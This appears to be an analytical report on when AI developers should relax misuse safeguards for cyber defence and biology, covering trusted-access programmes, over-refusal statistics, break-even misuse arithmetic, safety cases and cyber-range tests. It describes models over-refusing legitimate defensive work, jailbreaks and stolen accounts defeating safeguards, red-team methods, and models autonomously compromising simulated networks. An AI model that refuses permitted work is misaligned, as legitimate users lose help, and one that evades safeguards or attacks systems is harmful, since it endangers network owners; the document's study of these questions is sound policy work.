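# What evidence should justify relaxing AI misuse restrictions for defensive benefit

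## How misuse restrictions work and how developers relax them

Companies that build large AI models restrict what people can do with them. A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use of a model, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its traffic, checking who holds an account, or monitoring what the account does. These measures also obstruct people with good reasons to ask, because much technical knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. A hospital security team looking for weaknesses in its own network needs roughly the same help as an intruder. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic eased some of their restrictions on computer security and biology work, citing the benefit to defenders. A relaxation is a change of this kind, which lets some or all users do what a misuse safeguard used to block.

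OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes how the company's models answered a user who asked for a proof of concept for CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. A proof of concept is a small program that shows a flaw is exploitable by exploiting it. The same program can help a defender check that a patch works and help an attacker break into the many servers that have not yet been patched.

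Under the standard safeguards on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's general model, either the system flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model declined the request and offered substitutes, such as a scanner for affected versions or rules for searching server logs. On an account that OpenAI had vetted, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server, an exploit to run against it, and notes on setup and mitigation. When the user then asked to try the exploit on a live website, the model refused on the vetted account too, but offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group under stricter verification, built the tool and tested it successfully on the local test server.

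The answer depended on which account sent the request. Nothing in the request showed who owned the live website, and an attacker could have typed the same sentence. Differences in the models' capability mattered little, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

### Layers of safeguards and the errors they make

The innermost layer is the model's own training. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and automated classifiers that watch for suspicious activity. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests and outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. The outer layers are identity checks, account security, terms of use and monitoring, which may catch misuse only after it happens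 but can lead to the user losing the account. Developers combine these layers because each fails in different ways. If a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, defeats the trained refusal, the classifier might still catch the request. If a thief uses a vetted user's password to get past the identity check, monitoring may be the only safeguard left.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) compares the effects of removing system-level filters and training a model to refuse less. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests involving chains of exploits, ways around authentication, and privilege escalation, which means gaining more control over a machine than one's account should allow. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, completed 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on and 2.0% with the system-level filters removed, as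 they are for vetted defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

On these requests the filters were close to redundant, because the model itself would have refused nearly everything they caught. This doesn't show that filters do little in general, since OpenAI chose requests from the far end of the range, and it says that the same filters do block legitimate defensive work. But when a developer announces that it has "removed" a safeguard, the effect depends entirely on which other safeguards remain. The figures also measure only how often a model responds, not whether its responses helped anyone defend anything.

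A classifier can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Classifiers usually score each request and block everything above a threshold, so a stricter threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. Developers of powerful models tend to deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This band of blocked requests is called the safety margin.

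The margin has been wide in computer security. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's generally available models as "conservative" and says they block most cyber work. According to the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, any user can still have the models review code for security, patch known issues and look for flaws in the user's own source code. The classifiers may block malware analysis or checks on whether a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

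Better classifiers can narrow the margin only so far, because people with different intentions can send the same request. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come before a responsible repair or a break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people send that request in a month and ten of them mean harm. Blocking it produces 9,990 false positives, while allowing it produces ten false negatives. Even a better classifier cannot tell the two groups apart from that sentence alone, although the rest of the conversation may help. When it doesn't, the developer needs information about the person.

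Whether a few malicious users matter more than the many legitimate ones depends on what they do with the model's answers and what they could have done without them. Marginal uplift is what a user can do with the relaxed model beyond what they could do with tools already available to them. OpenAI relied on a similar idea in February 2026, when it predicted that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. If that is right, relaxing a restriction helps attackers less than it seems to. It also helps defenders less, since they can download the same models, so a developer who accounts for these alternatives when estimating harm must also do so when estimating benefit.

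### Three routes to relaxation

The simplest way to relax a restriction is to permit more for every user. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.1, a general-release model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model can now look for software flaws but not develop exploits for them, and this change accounts for part of a 60% fall in false positives in cybersecurity. Because part of the fall comes from permitting more, the percentage alone is poor evidence that the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This approach immediately helps people who would never fill in an application, such as a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, but it also helps anonymous attackers.

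Trusted access means looser safeguards for users whose identity and work the developer has checked. The developer must first decide which activities these users can unlock. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* kept some activities blocked whatever an applicant wrote on the standard form. Others, which it called high-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive security tools, were blocked by default but open to defenders who applied. The weakness of trusted access is that the developer checks a person or firm only once, before granting access, while the risk arises later, in particular requests. Even if the firm is honest, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen laptop could misuse its access.

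A developer can also give users only a model's output, without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for this approach with Mythos, the company's most cyber-capable family of models. It argues that the risk is greatest when users have direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot do this. In Claude Security, a scanning product, Mythos 5 reads a customer's code and returns each finding with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, which a person must approve before anyone applies it. Partner companies can build the model into their own defensive tools on similar terms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a related arrangement, in which partners use the company's restricted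 models within supervised engagements for client organisations.

Anthropic's argument is plausible, but in August it was based on design and had no misuse figures to support it. It works better for finished patches than for lists of unpatched flaws ranked by severity. A patch is mostly useful to the person who has to apply it, although it also points to the flaw it repairs, while a list of unpatched flaws is useful to anybody. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, and much of this route's safety depends on that condition being met.

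### OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex model and $10 million in credits for defensive work. The pilot had an invitation-only tier for researchers who needed even more permissive models. By May, OpenAI offered the three levels of access from the React example: the default model, the same model with looser filters for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The middle level still blocked credential theft, stealth, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems.

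In August the company reorganised access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the system-level cyber filters, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security research. Both are open to individuals and organisations. OpenAI listed the entry controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. From September it also required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. It acknowledged researchers' complaints of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests described above.

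The newest step is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) counts it as OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year and reports that a select group of Daybreak Red customers got it first, with the rest of Red due to follow over the following weeks. OpenAI also tightened the conditions of use. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) lists extra identity and account-security requirements, more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user requests high-risk actions, and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself.

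Between May and November, OpenAI's cyber offering changed from a less restricted model to one that is also more capable. GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, which Red customers now receive, does better than the general GPT-6 Astra at most security work, including requests that Astra is willing to answer, according to an OpenAI passage that Johnson quotes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

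If a security team finds more flaws after it gets GPT-6 Cyber, the gain might come from fewer refusals or from the model's additional skill, and only a gain from fewer refusals is an argument for relaxing a restriction. A less restricted model can also perform worse. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the more restricted GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

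Google has gone down the same road. Its Fairwind Program, Shao reports, offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### Anthropic: the Cyber Verification Program

For six months Anthropic ran two programmes side by side. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, and the original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable at cyber work. On 6 October 2026 the company combined them, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported. The new programme has three tiers, which all include Mythos models but differ in how much the safeguards allow. The terms below come from a later edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

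| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Proof | Verified identity or business; description of the work | Also evidence of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems; tasks that Red Team Access does not permit; joint review with the US government |
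| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For this tier, it must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the authentication must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be acceptable.

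The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An in-house team must show that its employer runs a real security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least twelve months. It must also name its leader, give its approximate headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A specialist testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, from a list that includes industry accreditations and a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can instead provide a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted piece of recent client work. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee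 approval. Organisations in this tier must also attest that they conduct background checks and control the devices their staff use.

These are sensible ways to establish that an applicant works in security, but they are weaker evidence of what the applicant will do. At least one of them may also be losing its value. Credit for discovering a vulnerability used to imply scarce expertise, but Anthropic (2026) observed, when it launched its Cyber Mission two days after the new tiers, that vulnerabilities are now easier to find than ever. This is because of models like the ones that such credit helps applicants get access to.

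Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule misses attackers who don't state their intent. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers could prompt the model themselves. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

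Anthropic's stated reasons for rejecting an applicant to the programme also include the organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. An honest applicant can fail on all three counts, so Anthropic is judging where a capability might end up as well as who is asking for it.

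Only Specialized Access comes close to testing need, because applicants must detail the activities they cannot carry out in the tier below. This roughly addresses the marginal question of what the access adds, but it compares the access only with Anthropic's own lower tier, not with everything else an applicant could use. The published entry conditions for the other two tiers establish who applicants are and what work they do. Applicants do not have to show that looser safeguards would make any system safer.

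### Biology

Both companies run similar programmes in the life sciences, with stricter limits on who can take part. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's model for life sciences research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI sponsors access for developers who build defences against biological threats, and has extended access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA so that laboratories can catch dangerous ones. Another recipient, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, wants to speed up vaccine development against epidemic threats.

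OpenAI's mainline models have a separate biology tier that is open only to organisations, unlike Daybreak, which independent researchers can join. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The form also covers controls against insiders: channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for overseeing access. Members must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

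Anthropic has been even more restrictive. As of August 2026, its Fable models were to continue blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in biology and chemistry with the Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. A different Claude model may handle some sensitive requests, so a block does not always mean a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*. The company has worked with the US government on an access scheme for the Mythos models, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which had begun to enrol participants by late August. Approval for cyber work does not lift the biology safeguards, which apply in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program.

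Evidence of defensive benefit can also take longer to gather in biology than in cybersecurity. A security team can count the flaws it has found, but a biological countermeasure can take years to prove itself. The organisations that OpenAI presents as early users of GPT-Rosalind describe what they are excited to test, intend to integrate and may help to strengthen. That is natural for a new programme, but it means that the relaxation comes well before the evidence of benefit.

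### The claim of defensive benefit

All of these programmes assume that defenders will gain more than attackers. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its models could meaningfully raise the baseline of cyber defence, and in August it called wide access for defenders crucial despite the acknowledged risks of misuse. Developers have mostly supported this assumption with counts of vulnerabilities, completion rates and customer testimonials. A count of vulnerabilities is a surrogate measure, an early and easily counted result that stands in for the outcome that matters, in this case attacks prevented. Anthropic wrote in October that its Glasswing partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, but that it had not yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk. Even for the company reporting them, then, a large number of discovered flaws does not settle whether relaxing restrictions helps defenders,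 which leaves open what evidence should.

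## Weighing defensive gains against added misuse

A developer who relaxes a misuse safeguard is betting on two quantities that nobody observes directly: attacks that never happen because defenders had better help, and attacks that happen only because attackers did. The rule for comparing them is short. Relax now if

ΔB > ΔH + W

ΔB is the expected harm that defenders would prevent only with the relaxed model. ΔH is the expected harm that attackers would cause only with the relaxed model. W, the value of waiting, is the net benefit the developer could expect from keeping the restriction for now and deciding later with more information. All three need a common unit, such as dollars over the same period, which means putting a price on lives.

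Both ΔB and ΔH therefore count only uplift over the restricted model and the other tools people already have. If a relaxed model finds 100 flaws in a hospital's network and a free scanner would have found 70 of them, only the other 30 count as a benefit of the relaxation.

People who argue about refusals often apply this discount to only one side. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that, in tests, models refused requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a system to leave attackers fewer openings), and refused users more often when they said they were authorised. The paper adds that attackers with unaligned tools don't face these refusals. This is a good reason to expect a small ΔH, but it implies a large ΔB only if defenders can't or won't use the same tools. Some probably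 can't, for legal or contractual reasons, and a developer could ask applicants whether this applies to them.

### The break-even misuse rate

In an example with invented numbers, each approved account prevents 0.01 serious breaches a year and a serious breach costs $5 million. The benefit is therefore $50,000 per account-year (one approved account in use for one year). The break-even misuse rate, at which harm equals benefit, is the benefit per account-year divided by the cost of one serious misuse. This calculation leaves out W for now. The break-even rate is one misuse per 1,000 account-years if a serious misuse costs $50 million, and one per million account-years if it costs $50 billion.

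With 10,000 approved accounts, a break-even rate of 1 in 1,000 allows ten serious misuses a year, and a rate of 1 in a million allows one a century. Most computer intrusions are closer to the $50 million case, where decent vetting might plausibly keep misuse below break-even. An engineered epidemic would do $50 billion in harm or much more, so a few years without a serious misuse among 10,000 accounts would be almost no evidence that access was safe.

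Cyber misuse can also be catastrophic in rare cases. Suppose one serious misuse in 1,000 costs $50 billion, perhaps because a self-spreading program shuts down hospitals and power companies in several countries, while the other 999 cost $50 million each. The average cost roughly doubles, to about $100 million, and the break-even rate falls to 1 in 2,000. The single catastrophe costs about as much as all the other cases together, so an estimate of ΔH based on typical incidents could be badly wrong.

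For biology, $50 billion is probably too low. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled the narrow threat of a lone attacker engineering a virus to start an epidemic. The central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, which puts the cost of the epidemic at about $21 trillion. With a benefit of $50,000 per account-year, the break-even rate is about one such epidemic per 400 million account-years.

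The same model gives a rough estimate of the actual rate. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million capable people with laboratory biology doctorates would try to make a virus in a given year. In the model, a future AI system that coached users through both laboratory work and attack planning would raise the share of these scientists who could succeed from 20% to 40%, and about a fifth of attacks would grow into an epidemic. Multiplying these figures, and ignoring attempts that the authorities stop, gives one extra epidemic per 83 million account-years, about five times the break-even rate. Vetting should lower this rate, since the figures are averages for a whole profession, but nobody knows by how much.

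Most of the added risk in Righetti's model comes from some 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, of whom the AI would enable an extra 10%. This supports the developers' decision to limit biology access to institutions. In the model, the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% without further safeguards, but the 90% interval around the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and estimated a somewhat smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

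The enormous stakes in biology raise the potential benefits of access as well as the potential harms. If access gave a firm that screens DNA orders a 1 in 100 million chance each year of stopping a $21 trillion epidemic, that alone would be worth about $210,000 per account-year, four times the benefit in the example. Whether biology access is a good bet therefore depends on probabilities far too small to measure by counting events, and the arithmetic doesn't show that it is always a bad one.

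### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Economists developed the idea behind W for decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness that nobody could restore. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back from an irreversible step, even for someone who doesn't dislike risk. Henry showed the same independently that year. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying such a step.

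In another invented example, a relaxation has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a net benefit of $10 million a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that attackers learn to exploit it, causing a net loss of $30 million a year. Testing will show within a year which is the case.

- If the developer cannot take the relaxation back, relaxing now is worth 0.8 × $20 million − 0.2 × $60 million = $4 million.
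- If the developer waits a year and relaxes only after a good test result, the expected value is 0.8 × $10 million = $8 million.
- If the developer can fully reverse the relaxation after a year, relaxing now is worth 0.8 × $20 million − 0.2 × $30 million = $10 million.

The irreversible relaxation would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because its value, $4 million, is positive, but waiting is worth $8 million (W). The reversible relaxation is worth more than waiting, although W and the yearly gains, losses and probabilities are the same. Only part of W comes from learning, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, identifies that part with quasi-option value. Waiting a year and then relaxing without test results would be worth $2 million, so the information is worth the other $6 million.

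Waiting has this value only if someone uses the time to gather evidence. Meanwhile, defenders go without the first year's protection, which is the main argument against delay. Developers can learn some facts, such as how often vetted users abuse their access, only after granting access. This favours starting with a small relaxation that the developer can reverse.

How reversible a relaxation is depends on what users take away from it. A developer can close an account or restore a filter within hours, but it can't recall knowledge, stolen data, an exploit saved to disk, or a capability copied by training another model on the relaxed model's answers. An exploit becomes less useful as people patch the flaw, whereas a method for making a pathogen spread more easily may stay dangerous for decades. Defensive gains can last too, since a repaired flaw stays repaired after the account closes. A relaxation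 that mostly produces patches is therefore much easier to justify than one that mostly produces attack methods, even if the two look equally risky over the first month.

### Models of offence and defence

Opening a capability to everyone strengthens both attackers and defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who gains when both invest more in finding software flaws. In its model, a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The expected number of zero-days, meaning flaws that only the attacker knows, is A × (N − D) / N, as long as neither side has found every flaw.

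When attackers and defenders increase their search effort equally, the increase favours offence at first and defence later. In a system with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days, because the two sides will have found few of the same flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, because the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds.

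The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions did not alter the basic mechanism. Overlapping discoveries help the defender, since a flaw that both sides know is no longer a zero-day. Two people who use the same AI model may well find the same flaws, which is a point in favour of wide access. Garfinkel and Dafoe still judged the short-term effect of automated discovery to be ambiguous. Their curve also can't guide a particular decision without a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, which nobody has for most software.

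A more serious gap is that the defender in this model only has to find a flaw, while in reality somebody must also fix it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the important change for defenders is how quickly they can turn candidate flaws into validated findings and patches, not discovery alone. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, and the number of attackers targeting each flaw can grow until it is patched. In its model, the expected number of exploits remains finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. In an illustration from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up both the arrival of flaws and the attacks on them fourfold while defensive resources stay fixed, and the expected backlog of open flaws grows substantially.

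These models are stylised, but each implies that if a hospital already has more known flaws than its staff can patch, a tool that finds another thousand may add almost nothing to ΔB. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar objection to reading Garfinkel and Dafoe as good news, because defence eventually gains the advantage only if companies invest in it, and many do not.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) includes the AI developer in its model, deciding when a new AI system reaches the attacker and when it reaches the defender. The two sides then race over one to three flaws in week-long rounds. The defender has to detect a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch.

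When attackers and defenders both moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Defenders' welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is the damage from a fully exposed flaw in one round. Giving defenders Mythos Preview first, while attackers stayed a generation behind, improved welfare to −9.47 and reduced attack frequency to 0.26. With two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks.

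The direction of this result seems more trustworthy than its size. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how fast attackers and defenders work, so they asked five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, to estimate the rates from benchmarks. When the researchers varied those estimates, giving defenders a head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of runs. But every run assumed that attackers get nothing from the new model during the head start, which sets misuse of trusted access to zero, and that is the quantity a developer most needs to know. The result supports giving defenders access first if vetting works, but it doesn't show how well vetting has to work.

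A developer should not assume that a defensive advantage measured at launch will last. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a unit of defensive AI can start out more effective than a unit of offensive AI, but this advantage can erode because the defender's own investment raises the return to further attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, and notes that the balance depends partly on who gets access to models. The trend in attacks is also hard to interpret, because a rise in recorded attacks could come from better detection.

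None of this carries over safely to biology, which has no equivalent of sending a patch to a million machines overnight. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raised an early version of this concern, that even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. A head start is worth less to defenders if the defence takes years to build or doesn't exist.

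### Differential access

In 2025, policy researchers proposed "differential access", or shaping who can use AI with strong cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They complained that developers usually consider the harm a capability might do without asking whether important defenders could safely adopt it. Their proposal has three levels. Under Promote Access, developers open lower-risk capabilities to everyone or encourage defenders to use them. Under Manage Access, vetted defenders get riskier capabilities with controls and monitoring. Under Deny by Default, only a select few get the most dangerous capabilities, although the operator can still run the model for other organisations and share the results.

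The developer picks a level by assessing the model's abilities and the defender's "level", which combines maturity (whether an organisation can use the tool securely) with criticality (how much others depend on it). Criticality is a rough guide to ΔB and maturity to ΔH, but organisations often rate high on one and low on the other. A small water utility, for example, may be critical to a whole town and have nobody who could keep a powerful hacking tool safe. The proposal would reach such organisations through security vendors and service providers. This seems right, and it resembles the products that Anthropic and OpenAI have since built with partners.

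The proponents acknowledged that without rigorous threat models for each domain, developers would find it difficult to justify or calibrate levels of access. They also wrote that much uncertainty remained about which AI-enabled cyber threats were the largest, and they left open whether attackers would respond by hacking the chosen defenders. So the proposal helps a developer decide whom to consider first, but it gives no numerical threshold for unacceptable misuse.

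### A safety case for misuse safeguards

The most developed attempt to supply such a number is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could build one. The paper considers only novices with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

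The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of what someone would ask on the way to causing harm. A red team, people whom the developer pays to defeat its safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer records how long each member takes to get one useful answer, two, and so on. It adds a time penalty for every ban that would have occurred, rather than banning red-team accounts, because bans would slow the search for jailbreaks. A separate team works out how long a banned user would need to get a new account. The resulting curve shows how much time someone must spend getting past the safeguards to get a given number of harmful answers.

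An "uplift model" turns this time into risk. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The developer estimates p(t) for a world without the AI model and for a model without safeguards. It then shifts the second curve to the right by the time that the red team needed. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model.

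Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice with an unrestricted model reaches a 10% chance of success after 30 days, and that getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, for a total of 90. If half of all attempts last 30 days and only one in twenty lasts 90, the safeguards prevent most of the harm because most people give up before then. A relaxation that cuts the extra time from 60 days to 5 would remove most of that protection. A developer could run the evaluation with the current safeguards and again with the relaxed ones, then use the difference in R as its estimate of ΔH.

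After release, the red team keeps working, with access to any jailbreaks that circulate online, and the developer commits to correcting the deployment within a month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to make use of the jailbreak, so correcting the deployment within a month was quick enough.

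This improves on reporting that a red team "found no major problems", because others can identify errors in each step. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its six assumptions are false but that a developer can make them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. Righetti instead assumes that AI help doubles the share of capable people without a doctorate who would try. If that is right, relaxing restrictions raises the number of attempts, a, as well as p(t), and an evaluation that measures only jailbreaking time will miss part of the increase.

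Much of the supporting evidence in the safety case is expert judgement, and experts have a poor record here. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to AI models would complete three core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

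Experts don't always err on the side of caution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Experts had overestimated how much AI helped novices with hands-on work and underestimated its knowledge, and a safety case needs estimates of both. The median expert in that study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders. This large reduction is for both measures combined, so it doesn't show how much risk would return if a developer relaxed only its own safeguards.

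The safety case applies least well to trusted access, because it assumes novices who have to get past safeguards, and a vetted user has had many of those safeguards removed. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account may need almost no time to evade the ones that remain, and the main barriers are the identity check and the monitoring. A developer would need a red team that tries to obtain, steal or abuse an approved account, and a threat model that includes skilled professionals.

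Speed is a further problem. Clymer and colleagues warn that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause great harm, and that they have no solution for threats that unfold faster than a developer can respond. If making a virus takes months, the developer has time to notice a new jailbreak and close it. But an attacker can get a working exploit for a widely used web framework in a single conversation and use it the same afternoon.

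## Benchmark, simulated-attack and human-trial evidence

A developer can measure part of ΔB and ΔH before relaxing any restrictions. Testers can turn off a model's safeguards and have it attack a dummy network, count the working exploits it writes, or compare volunteers randomly assigned to work with or without AI help. Most of these controlled tests measure attack capability.

### Simulated company networks

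The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, runs them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack without human help. In The Last Ones, one of its earlier ranges, the attack takes 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an industrial control range in 3 of 10.

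The Last Ones was an easy target. AISI had built an attack route into the network, left the network undefended, and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors its machines for malicious activity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login credentials. Its only instruction was to recover the research domain administrator's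 password hash, a scrambled form of the password that attackers can often use in place of the password itself.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model from a few months earlier, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

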